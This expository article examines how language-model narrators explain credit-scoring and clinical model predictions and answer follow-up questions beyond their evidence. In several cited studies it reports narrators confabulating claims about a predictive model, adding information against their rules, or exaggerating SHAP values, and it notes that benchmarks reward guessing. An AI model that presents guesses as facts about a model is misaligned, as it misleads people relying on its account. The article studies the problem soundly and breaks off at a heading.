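# Follow-up questions that a model explanation cannot answer

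## What the narrator is given and what people ask next

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It usually studies predictive models, which learn from past cases how to turn facts about a new case into a prediction. A typical example is a bank's credit scorer, which takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record (its "features") and produces a score. The bank lends to people who score high enough. Many such models are too complicated for anyone to trace from input to output, so researchers have built explanation methods that probe a model and return something simpler, such as a list of numbers, a chart, or a statement of what would have changed the result.

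Few borrowers can read such a chart unaided, and developers have begun to give the explanation method's output to a language model, which puts it into words and takes questions. A language model in this role is a narrator, which uses that output to explain another model's prediction in conversation. Unless it has further tools, the narrator has no other access to the predictive model. According to *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), conversation is becoming the main medium for explanations of AI systems.

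People tend to ask further questions in conversation, but the narrator's material is fixed. A borrower who hears that a low income hurt the application may then ask about things the explanation does not contain.

### The explanation in hand

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 30 thousand a year. The credit scorer gives the application a 20. The average score is 30, and the bank approves at 45. The bank runs two explanation methods, one of which returns −10 for income and 0 for every other feature. The other returns a single line stating that the application would be approved at an income of 50 thousand.

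The −10 is one number in a feature attribution, which lists each feature's contribution to one prediction, relative to a baseline. A common kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) repeats the analogy in which the features are the players and the prediction is the payout.

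Suppose that someone learns the facts about the applicant one at a time. Before any facts arrive, the best guess at the score is the average, 30. Each fact moves the guess, and after the last one the guess equals the actual score. How far a given fact moves it can depend on which facts came earlier, so the Shapley value averages the movement over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

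Here $F$ is the set of all features, $i$ is the feature of interest, and $S$ is any group of the other features. The term $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when one knows only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in that expectation when one also learns feature $i$, and the fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose there are two features, income and years in the current job. The guess is 30 with neither known, 20 with only income known, 30 with only the years known, and 20 with both known. Learning income lowers the guess by 10 whether it comes first or second, so its SHAP value is −10. Learning the years doesn't change the guess in either order, so their SHAP value is 0.

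The contributions always add up to the prediction minus the average:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathrm{E}[f]$$

For the applicant, −10 + 0 = 20 − 30. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one set of attributions satisfies it together with two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes the feature contribute more. The exact sum takes a lot of computation, and common approximations treat the features as independent.

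The formula does not include the approval threshold. The applicant scored 25 points below it, but the attribution explains only the 10 points between the applicant's score and the average score, which is also too low for approval.

The line "approved at income 50" is a counterfactual explanation, a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the predictive model gives a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. To produce a counterfactual, they change some variables, hold the others constant, and report the new result. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they note that any decision has many counterfactuals and that several different ones may help a person more than the nearest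 one. A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, not how the world is. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. Counterfactuals about star signs would correctly describe that person's judgements even if Capricorns were no more trustworthy than anyone else.

A third kind of explanation, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, will matter later, although this applicant's narrator does not have one. It shows how the prediction for one case changes as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The applicant's ICE curve for income would plot the scorer's output for the same application with incomes of 20, 25, 30 and so on. The score would be 20 at an income of 30 and at least 45 at an income of 50.

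Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) devised these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because the older plots, which average over all cases, could mislead. In one simulation of 1,000 cases, a variable raised or lowered the outcome depending on the sign of another variable. The average plot was roughly flat, as if the variable had no effect, while the individual curves rose or fell steadily.

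A careful narrator given the attribution and the counterfactual might write: "Your application scored 20, and approval requires 45. The average score is 30. Your income accounts for the whole 10-point difference between your score and that average. The bank would have approved you if your income had been 50 thousand and everything else had stayed the same." The narrator's input supports each of these sentences.

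The applicant then asks three questions. Why did my income matter? What if I earned 40? Is the model fair?

### What people ask

Researchers usually take their list of user questions from the XAI Question Bank in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). The bank has nine categories. "Input", "Output" and "Performance" questions cover the training data, what the system produces and how well it performs. "How" questions cover the model's overall logic, while "Why" and "Why not" questions concern a particular prediction. "What if" questions are about the prediction for a changed case, "How to be that" questions are about what change would bring a different prediction, and "How to still be this" questions are about what changes would keep the prediction the same.

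How the question bank was made affects how far to rely on it. Liao and colleagues first listed the questions that the explanation methods available at the time could answer. They then took the list to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM and asked what the users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the rest as specific to one product and put the remaining 24 under a further heading, Others.

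The questions that fell outside the list included follow-ups about why a model uses a certain feature, which is one way to read "why did my income matter?" That is a natural question to ask after seeing an attribution, but the list started from what attributions and related methods can answer.

"What if I earned 40?" does have a category. A designer working on a sales tool had tried LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but it could not answer the designer's next question, whether a skinny cut would have done better. The designers recalled only three user questions about changed cases, but few commercial products offered such explanations at the time. Liao and colleagues expected demand to grow once people knew they could ask.

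Fairness comes up under Input and is not one of the nine categories itself. The Input questions added from the interviews include ones about biases in the training data and the sampling of important subgroups.

All of this came through designers at a single company. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the bank directly with users, asking 12 art historians to think aloud while searching museum collections with an image-retrieval system. The bank's 49 questions did not cover everything the historians wanted to know, so the researchers added 11 more, including a frequent one about who is responsible for the system. The researchers also struggled to tell some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. The bank holds up reasonably well as a checklist, but the number of questions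 counted in each category depends a good deal on who sorts them.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, later turned the bank into a procedure in which product teams collect users' questions and match each type to a technique that can answer it. The teams do this matching during design, but a narrator gets questions that nobody planned for.

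*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) was an early attempt to find out what people ask after an explanation, with a human expert in the narrator's place. Participants saw explanations of an image classifier's predictions, then typed questions to what appeared to be an AI system but was actually the expert. The study collected 60 of these conversations. A control group spent 15 minutes reading the explanation instead. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers from explanations alone. With LIME explanations, accuracy rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after reading. With Grad-CAM, which overlays a heatmap on the image, accuracy rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after reading.

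The participants asked 397 questions:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Basic concepts of explanation methods | 95 |
| How the explanation methods work | 91 |
| Basic concepts in machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, performance and limits of the models | 68 |
| Other explanations | 42 |
| Reading the diagram | 16 |

Hardly anyone needed help reading the heatmap, but several participants had a more basic misunderstanding. They thought it recorded body heat and asked how the system measured the temperature of an animal in a photograph. The experts could correct this from what they already knew, and could answer most of the questions in the table the same way. The setting was also favorable, because the researchers had picked images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, and the participants were students and staff of one university.

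A successor study, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaced the expert with a trained vision-language model. It grouped the questions into generic questions about AI, questions about the explanation on screen, and extended questions.

### What an answer needs

A narrator cannot tell from a question's topic whether it is in a position to answer, so it is more useful to consider what evidence a truthful answer would rest on.

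The narrator can look up the answers to some questions in the explanation it was given. For example, a loan applicant might ask which feature pulled their score below the average and by how much, or ask for an income at which the bank would have approved them.

Other questions need another computation on the predictive model. Neither the attribution nor the counterfactual settles "What if I earned 40?", and the direct way to find out is to run the scorer on the same application with the income changed. A request for a second opinion may also need a new computation. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a rejected loan applicant who has just seen a feature attribution, and it classifies follow-ups by whether they complement, replace or validate the first explanation. An applicant who wants validation might ask for an attribution from a different algorithm,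 which would then have to be run.

Other questions need evidence from outside the predictive model, so rerunning the scorer on this one applicant will not answer them. Training data can show why a model came to weigh income as it does. Records of group outcomes can show whether the bank turns down some groups more often, or more often by mistake. Whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay is a causal fact about borrowers. The bank's reason for using income as an input can be learned only from the scorer's designers or their documents.

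A single question can fall into more than one of these categories. If an applicant asks "Why did my income matter?" and means "how did it affect my score?", the answer is already available, and it is −10. If the applicant means "why does the model care about income at all?", the answer has to come from the training data or the designers. Answering "Is the model fair?" requires predictions for many people, their group membership, probably their repayment records, and a decision about which meaning of fairness to apply. Questions about what a word means, which made up many of the 397 questions in the 2023 study, don't fit any of the categories because they aren't about a particular model.

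Whether a question can be answered also depends on which explanation the person is looking at. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses "explanatory scope" for the set of conclusions that someone can validly draw from an explanation. A question is out of scope when its answer does not follow from the explanation, even if other evidence would supply it. Xuan and colleagues showed people three explanations of one credit applicant's score and asked the same four questions about each. The table shows which explanations they judged able to support an answer to each question.

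| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on this score? | yes | no | no |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | yes | no | no |
| Would a higher value of this feature raise or lower the score? | no | no | yes |
| What change would reach a given target score? | no | yes | yes |

Each of the four questions has at least one explanation that answers it, but no explanation answers all four. ICE curves show what change would reach a target as long as the change is to a single feature, which is how the researchers posed the question in their later online study. Adding the effects from several curves gives the wrong result when features interact, as they did in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues.

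The loan applicant's question "what would get me approved?" is out of scope for the attribution but in scope for the counterfactual, so a narrator that has both can answer it. An ICE curve for income would also bring "what if I earned 40?" into scope, but not the question about fairness. In the online study, 77.5% of the queries people typed were out of scope for the explanation on their screen.

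There are three views on what the narrator should do with a question that the explanation cannot answer. The first is that it should answer from general knowledge, because a language model has learned a lot about lending and machine learning, and a sensible reply is more useful to the applicant than none. The second is that it should decline and tell the applicant why the explanation cannot support an answer. The third is that it should run a further analysis by calling an explanation tool (a function that computes something on the predictive model or its data) and report the result.

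## The case for answering from general knowledge

"Your income contributed −10" is a correct answer to "why did my income matter?", but the applicant can do little with it. A loan officer would probably add that lenders care about income partly because people who earn more tend to have more left each month for repayments. A language model has learned enough about lending to add this too. It should do so on the first view of the narrator's job, because the number alone doesn't give the applicant the reason they asked for.

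### What the numbers leave out

People who work with attributions report similar trouble. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system for spotting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The developers first showed analysts a chart of SHAP values beside each risk score. The analysts found the charts slow to read and had to know how the developers had defined each feature. A language model could describe a SHAP value of +0.34 for `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum` as a sudden spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term level. The analysts said such summaries helped them form a first hypothesis about an alert more quickly.

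The heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* had less trouble with SHAP charts. One said they didn't know what a SHAP value was, but most found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation. They also wanted additions, such as the normal range for each measurement. Normal ranges aren't part of an attribution, but they appear many times in a language model's training data.

Human advisers routinely supply this kind of background. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues found that clinicians often cite scientific papers when checking each other's suggestions. The researchers then designed a tool that uses GPT-3 to find such evidence for an AI system's suggestions. Yang said in Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague* that teaching doctors how the AI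 makes its predictions had not been enough. A medical paper can help a doctor judge whether a suggestion is sound, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the suggestion.

### Stories written from attributions

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, tested whether stories serve people better than charts. Their method, XAIstories, prompts GPT-4 to turn a prediction and its explanation into a narrative. For SHAP values, the prompt describes the dataset, explains how SHAP works and lists the case's features and their SHAP values in a table. GPT-4 must then write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made the prediction, using the features with the largest SHAP values.

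The word "plausible" encourages a language model to use general knowledge. In a story about a student predicted to fail mathematics, GPT-4 wrote that the student's poor health could be making it hard to focus, although the table has no information about focus. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) explicitly asked for such additions, as short suggestions for why each feature could have contributed. They call them "assumptions" and score them separately from faithfulness, because nobody can check them against the SHAP table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) treats links between cause and effect as part of what makes a text a narrative rather than just a description of the scores.

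In one of four surveys by Martens and colleagues, 66 lay people found the SHAP stories convincing 93.2% of the time. In another, 36 data scientists found them convincing 77.8% of the time. The lay readers saw the features and the story but no SHAP values, so they could judge only whether the story sounded right. A survey about misclassified images suggests how easily a story can sound right. Of 82 people who first wrote their own account of the mistake, 75.4% found GPT-4's version at least as convincing when GPT-4 had a counterfactual to work from, and 66.8% did when it had no explanation at all.

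The remaining survey is better evidence because it tested understanding. Sixty-eight people played a bank employee and answered questions about a credit model, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart.

| Task | With a story | With a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of why the applicant got this assessment | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
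| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make a lending decision (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The gain on the summary task was very large, but the survey had no plain-text version of the SHAP values without the added reasons. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from general knowledge and how much from reading sentences instead of a chart. The prediction task is more interesting for this view because SHAP values can't settle such a question, so people had to go beyond them. Those with a story guessed right more often, though about a third of them still guessed wrong.

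Five of the data scientists objected that the stories contain assumptions that may be incorrect, which one described as "postulating beyond the facts." Martens and colleagues accept the point, but note that people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story.

One way to improve on this is to control where the general knowledge comes from. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in the hospital. For each of the 18 measures in the basic model, they compiled a threshold from the medical literature and a short interpretation. For blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, the threshold is 43 mg/dL. The narrator receives this table along with the features SHAP ranks highest, the patient's notes and entries from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. In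 a sample narrative, it wrote that the patient's high urea nitrogen suggested cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney problems worsen each other.

The SHAP output scored 0.270 out of 1 on "sensemaking" and the narrative scored 0.793. A second language model, gpt-oss:20b, rated both over 30 runs, with no clinicians involved, and it read the SHAP output as text rather than as a chart. Its criteria for sensemaking included whether the explanation constructs an interpretive narrative, which a list of contributions cannot do. The two scored almost the same on faithfulness to the model's inputs, at 0.753 for SHAP and 0.761 for the narrative. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the narrator sometimes added outside information despite explicit rules against it. They plan to have clinicians assess the system next, and until then the sensemaking scores are weak evidence of whether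 doctors understand more.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025), nine experts and 11 lay people compared a language model's replies with fixed templates in dialogues about loans and diabetes risk. Both groups found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful. The experts' ratings for factual correctness depended on what the model had to explain. When it explained a written passage of domain knowledge, they rated its replies 4.60 out of 5 and the templates 4.52. When it explained a set of SHAP values, they rated its replies 2.35 and the templates 4.55.

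Part of that gap arose because the researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier for lay users, and the language model sometimes misread which direction was good. The raters also agreed poorly with one another about factual correctness. Even so, the pattern is roughly what someone who favors answering from general knowledge would expect, since the language model did well at passing on facts about diabetes or credit but had trouble describing the predictive model.

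### "What if I had a higher income?"

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, give a worked example of a narrator that takes a follow-up question into territory the explanation doesn't cover. They propose explaining AI systems at three levels. The first draws on the model and knowledge of its domain, the second on interaction with users who have some expertise, and the third puts the results into everyday language for the public. One of their case studies is a dialogue with an applicant whose loan a bank's model has refused. The narrator has these SHAP values:

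| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 580 | −0.35 |
| Annual income | $28,000 | −0.25 |
| Existing debt | $10,000 | −0.15 |
| Employment length | not stated | +0.10 |

The applicant first asks why the bank refused the loan, and the narrator goes through the four values correctly. The applicant then asks, "What if I had a higher income?" The narrator replies that the SHAP value for income would probably become less negative, or even positive. It says that an income of around $50,000 might bring the value close to zero or above, making the model less confident about refusing. It adds that the outcome would still depend on the credit score and the debt, and that improving several factors usually helps more than improving one. It then offers to run a simulation for a specific income.

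GPT-4 wrote the replies from a description of the scenario and the applicant's questions, and nobody queried a predictive model to produce this answer. The SHAP value of −0.25 is for an income of $28,000, and GPT-4 had no SHAP value or prediction for any other income. The figure of $50,000 could only have come from GPT-4's general sense of incomes and loans. A simulation could have tested it, but the narrator guessed first and offered the simulation afterwards. Bello and colleagues intend the dialogue to illustrate their framework, and they list factual consistency among the problems that language models introduce.

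### Definitions, hypotheses and confabulated answers

A narrator can use general knowledge to define a term, to offer a hypothesis about the world, labelled as such, or to assert a fact about the predictive model. Only the third is a confabulated answer, meaning a plausible answer that the narrator presents as a fact about the model without evidence. The applicant with an income of 30 thousand and a score of 20 might get any of the three.

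If the applicant asks what "contribution" means, the narrator can give a **definition**: "A contribution shows how far one fact about you moved your score up or down from the average. Yours for income is −10, so your income lowered your score by 10 points compared with the average." The word means the same thing for every scorer, and the −10 comes from the attribution.

About two thirds of the questions people asked the human expert in the 2023 study were about basics like this. In *XAgent*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) built a chatbot for loan predictions that sends questions about terminology to the language model Llama-2. They know that Llama-2 sometimes makes things up, but for these questions they "favor an inaccurate answer over getting no answer at all." They are much stricter about the predictive model, and when the chatbot reports the output of an explanation method, they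 prompt Llama-2 to improve the wording without adding or omitting information. Narrators that can run analyses also need general knowledge, and the one in *SimXAI* (2026) can answer directly instead of calling a function.

If the applicant asks why the scorer uses income, the narrator can offer a **labelled hypothesis**: "The explanation I have doesn't show why the scorer uses income. In lending generally, people with higher incomes often find it easier to keep up repayments, and that may be the reason. I can't tell whether this scorer learned that pattern." The applicant gets a sensible idea to consider or raise with the bank, and knows that it comes from lending in general.

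A **confabulated answer** to the same question might be: "The scorer lowered your score because its training data showed that people who earn less than 35 thousand miss more payments." This is more satisfying to read, but the narrator has never seen the training data and made up the figure of 35 thousand. Even if the sentence turned out to be true, it would still be confabulated, because the narrator had no evidence for it when it answered.

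The reply about a higher income in the dialogue by Bello and colleagues is a borderline case. The words "likely" and "might" signal some doubt, but the $50,000 figure is still a claim about the bank's model, and the applicant can't tell that it is a guess. A properly labelled reply would be: "Lenders usually prefer higher incomes, but I haven't run the bank's model with a different income, so I don't know what it would decide."

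### Can a label solve the problem?

The main objection to answering from general knowledge is that a statement can be true of the world but false of the model. In another case study by Bello and colleagues, the applicant again has a credit score of 580 and an income of $28,000, but the model is a decision tree, which decides through a series of simple tests. The first test is whether the credit score is at least 600. The tree refuses everyone below that without testing their income, so this applicant would still be refused with an income of $50,000 or $500,000. Higher incomes do generally help people get loans, but a narrator that told this applicant so would be giving bad advice.

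The narrator in that case study has the tree's rules and correctly tells the applicant to get the credit score above 600. It then suggests paying bills on time, reducing debt and avoiding new credit inquiries, none of which is in the tree. Without general knowledge, the narrator could not have explained how to reach that score.

Answering from general knowledge is riskier when a model behaves oddly, and people often ask for explanations to find out whether it does. Martens and colleagues print a GPT-4 story about an applicant whose credit history had a negative SHAP value, even though the applicant had so far duly paid back existing credits. A bank employee might well suspect a fault in the model or want to look at the training data, but GPT-4 wrote only that the AI saw some risk in this factor. A narrator that explains every number plausibly will make a faulty model look reasonable too.

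Defenders of general knowledge can reply that labelling solves this. The narrator should separate information about the model from general knowledge about lending, and show the applicant which is which. Feustel and colleagues similarly recommend that systems help users tell grounded facts from the language model's inferences, partly because people can come to rely too much on conversational explanations.

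A system can build this separation into its design. *Enhancing Model Transparency* (2024) describes a system that offers domain knowledge alongside its explanations of the model. Users tended to judge the model's performance better when they had this knowledge, but they seldom asked for it. Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025) therefore had their system bring up domain knowledge unprompted, and tested this with 80 people in dialogues about loans and diabetes risk.

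Labels are easy to lose when a narrator combines its material. The NEURON narrator in effect labels each kind of evidence by giving it its own section, but then merges everything into a final interpretation. Its prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or attributions. A doctor who reads only the final interpretation can't tell which findings influenced the model's prediction and which came from the notes or the medical literature.

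Lay readers can't easily compensate for a missing label. In the comparison with templates, they rated the language model's replies about as factually correct as the templates, while the experts rated the replies clearly lower. An applicant probably won't notice when a narrator switches from describing lending in general to describing the bank's own scorer, so the narrator has to mark the change in the same sentence as the claim.

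## The case for declining and stating the limit

A wrong answer to "What if I earned 40?" could waste a year of the applicant's time. Suppose the narrator replies that 40 thousand would probably be enough. The applicant works extra shifts to reach 40 thousand and applies again, and the bank refuses again. The applicant had no access to the scorer and so could not have checked the reply beforehand. A narrator that stayed within its evidence would have declined to give a substantive answer, which researchers call abstention, and told the applicant what evidence was missing.

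Guesses also make well-founded answers less useful. The applicant hears "your income lowered your score by 10 points" and "40 thousand would probably be enough" from the same narrator in the same tone. If the guess about 40 thousand turns out to be wrong, the applicant has little reason to trust the 10-point figure, even though it was correct.

### Three ways to decline

At minimum, a narrator can say, "I can't answer that question." This is honest, but the applicant can't tell whether the question made no sense, the system failed, or the bank is keeping the answer secret.

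Giving a reason for the refusal removes that doubt: "I can't answer that from this explanation, because it has no result for an income of 40 thousand. It shows how your current income affected your score and gives one income at which the bank would have approved you."

A partial answer gives what the evidence supports and makes clear what is still unknown: "You scored 20 with an income of 30 thousand. With an income of 50 thousand and everything else the same, the bank would have approved you. I have no result for any income in between, so I don't know whether 40 thousand would be enough. The bank could find out by running the scorer again with that income."

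The partial answer is the most useful of these, but it takes care to write. Drawing a straight line from a score of 20 at an income of 30 to a passing score at 50 may give the wrong value for 40, because the score might jump at 35 or at 49. The answer also depends on how the bank produced the counterfactual. If the method guarantees that 50 is the lowest income that leads to approval, 40 would not be enough, and the narrator can tell the applicant so. If the method only looks for some income that works, 40 may or may not be enough.

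Giving the reason also helps because people tend to fill gaps in an explanation themselves. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about how they read each explanation. One saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values were too low and should go up, which a negative contribution doesn't show. Declining without a reason would leave this misreading in place, but stating the relevant limit and the reason for it addresses the misreading directly. The researchers call this a scope disclosure. In their online study, scope disclosures also improved people's understanding of the explanation.

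### When a guess is worth making

A narrator that never risks being wrong would never answer anything, so it needs some standard for how sure is sure enough. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point to the applicant, a wrong one costs 4, and silence is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worth on average

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 4 = 5p - 4$$

Answering gains the applicant points on average only when $p$, the narrator's chance of being right, is greater than 0.8. A narrator with a 70% chance of being right about the income of 40 would lose the applicant half a point on average by answering.

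The penalty of 4 is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does. If the penalty is $c$, the confidence threshold for answering is $c/(1+c)$, so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the inverse formula, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a threshold of $t$. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm, but that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. The paper therefore proposes that tests of language models state a threshold in their instructions.

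Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use right-or-wrong grading. A developer who chooses a narrator by its scores on such tests may be choosing one that guesses well.

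The alternative to guessing isn't always worth exactly 0 either. If it is worth $s$, the narrator should guess only when $5p - 4 > s$, that is, when $p$ is above $(4+s)/5$. This threshold rises as the alternative becomes more useful. A partial answer worth half a point raises it to 0.9, while a bare refusal that wastes the applicant's time, and so is worth minus half a point, lowers it to 0.7.

### Why the narrator's confidence is a poor guide

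The rule needs a value for $p$, and the narrator's own confidence is a poor source for it. Suppose one bank approves this applicant at any income from 35 thousand up, and another only from 50 thousand up. Both scorers give the applicant a 20, both attributions show −10 for income, and both counterfactual methods happen to return "approved at 50." The narrator receives the same input from each bank, so its confidence can't depend on which threshold the bank uses. If it gives both applicants the same answer about whether 40 thousand is enough, it misleads one of them.

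A language model's confidence often fails to show when it is guessing. It would if the model were perfectly calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions, using AUROC as the measure. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Confidence separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.84. It was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at 0.54 to 0.67, and larger models did not do consistently better.

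On real questions from Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption, the figure was 0.50 to 0.58. When asked outright whether a question was sound, the models scored 0.67 at best. Signals from inside the models worked better on both sets. On the first set, however, a simple classifier given only the words of each question scored 0.87, so the internal signals may partly reflect differences in wording. The models are also small by current standards, and stronger ones might do better.

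*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient. They were still often right, because they remembered the answer from training. Questions about a predictive model are harder in this respect, because a narrator can't remember an answer that was never in its training text, such as this applicant's score at an income of 40.

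Developers can also train a separate component to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this for the model Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using a scoring rule equivalent to the one above. On the trivia questions it was trained for, the component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system still scored worse than it would have by never answering. Such a filter might work for a bank with thousands of graded answers about its own scorer, but a new narrator won't have them.

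The more direct check compares the question with what the explanation can support. Xuan and colleagues wrote an entry for each explanation method that sets out its purpose, how it works, and which conclusions do not follow from it. For every question, a language model identifies what the person wants to know and compares this with the entry for the explanation on the screen. For "What if I earned 40?", the check would rely on a written statement that an attribution describes only the current income, not on whether the narrator could easily produce a reply about 40. The language model can still misread the question or the entry, but a developer can inspect and correct the entry.

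The stated limit has to describe what the narrator received. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk narrator that receives only the four largest feature contributions for each case. On average these make up 72.3% of the total size of the contributions, so more than a quarter never reaches the narrator. If an applicant asks about a feature outside the top four, the narrator can truthfully reply only that the feature was not among the four largest, not that it made no difference.

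### Ways to build a narrator that declines

The strictest design accepts only a fixed list of requests, often called intents. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) explains that many conversational explanation systems work this way because they need "a maximally faithful conversation, which black-box generation cannot provide." A language model only translates the user's question into a short formal query, and ordinary software then runs the matching operation. CoXQL is a dataset for training and testing this translation. It covers 31 operations, such as listing the most important features, generating a counterfactual or counting the model's mistakes.

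A fixed list of operations prevents the narrator from inventing results, but the system can still answer the wrong question. If the language model translates "What if I earned 40?" into a request for a counterfactual, the applicant gets the line about 50 thousand, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested, built on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, produced exactly the right query 93.81% of the time. A simpler method that matched each question to the most similar known one was right 44.25% of the time. Every test question had a correct query, so these figures don't measure how often a system would notice that no operation fits.

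Prompt rules are looser and much easier to add. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* scores accounts on 280 features and passes the ten with the largest SHAP values to the narrator. The prompt instructs the narrator to cite only those ten and not to speculate beyond the case data. The narrator must also fill in a fixed form with red flags, reasons and evidence, and tie each red flag to named features. A reviewer can then look up the feature behind each claim.

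The developers tested three language models on 20 alerts and still found errors. The models sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratios of incoming to outgoing money. Blinded evaluators rated the best model 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the worst 2.55. The developers responded with stricter rules and regular human review, but did not measure how much the rules helped. Even a rule against speculation leaves room for interpretation. For example, one sample narrative suggested that an account's pattern could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. SHAP values do not show anyone's intentions, though an analyst may want to read about them. The reports were also one-way, so the narrator never had to answer a follow-up question.

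The other approach makes the decision to answer a separate step. Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, has a language model choose between answering, asking and abstaining before another component writes the reply. The choice depends on what information is missing and whether the user could supply it. For the loan applicant it would work roughly like this:

| Question | What is missing | Action |
|---|---|---|
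| "What income would get me approved?" | Nothing | Answer: 50 thousand would |
| "What if I earned more?" | The income the applicant has in mind | Ask: how much more? |
| "What if I earned 40?" | The scorer's result at 40 | Abstain, and name the missing result |

The narrator uses the counterfactual to answer an applicant who replies "50" to the clarifying question. If an applicant replies "40", it declines to answer and explains why. If the narrator could not ask, it would have to guess what "more" meant or decline to answer both applicants.

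Baidya trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to make this choice for questions about policies, contracts and encyclopedia articles. It abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have, compared with 13.3% for the most elaborate system without such training. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the two figures come from different test sets and the paper gives the simplest system's rate as 9% in one place and 26% in another. The trained model chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions within a longer conversation. Baidya attributes this largely to a limit on input length that cut off earlier turns. This would be a serious weakness in a narrator, because its purpose is to handle follow-up questions.

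In one of the mistakes, the model was asked for Iceland's GDP. It found facts about Iceland's location and nickname and classified them as enough to answer, and the answering component made up a figure. Similarly, an attribution that lists the applicant's income could make a question about a different income look answerable.

A model can detect that information is missing and still answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained a reasoning model on problems with missing premises. Afterwards, the model noted the missing information in its reasoning on 77.8% of such problems but abstained on only 63.6%. They then trained models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. These models abstained in nearly all the cases where they had detected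 missing information. A narrator could likewise commit to the result of its scope check before drafting a reply.

### Whether language models abstain when they should

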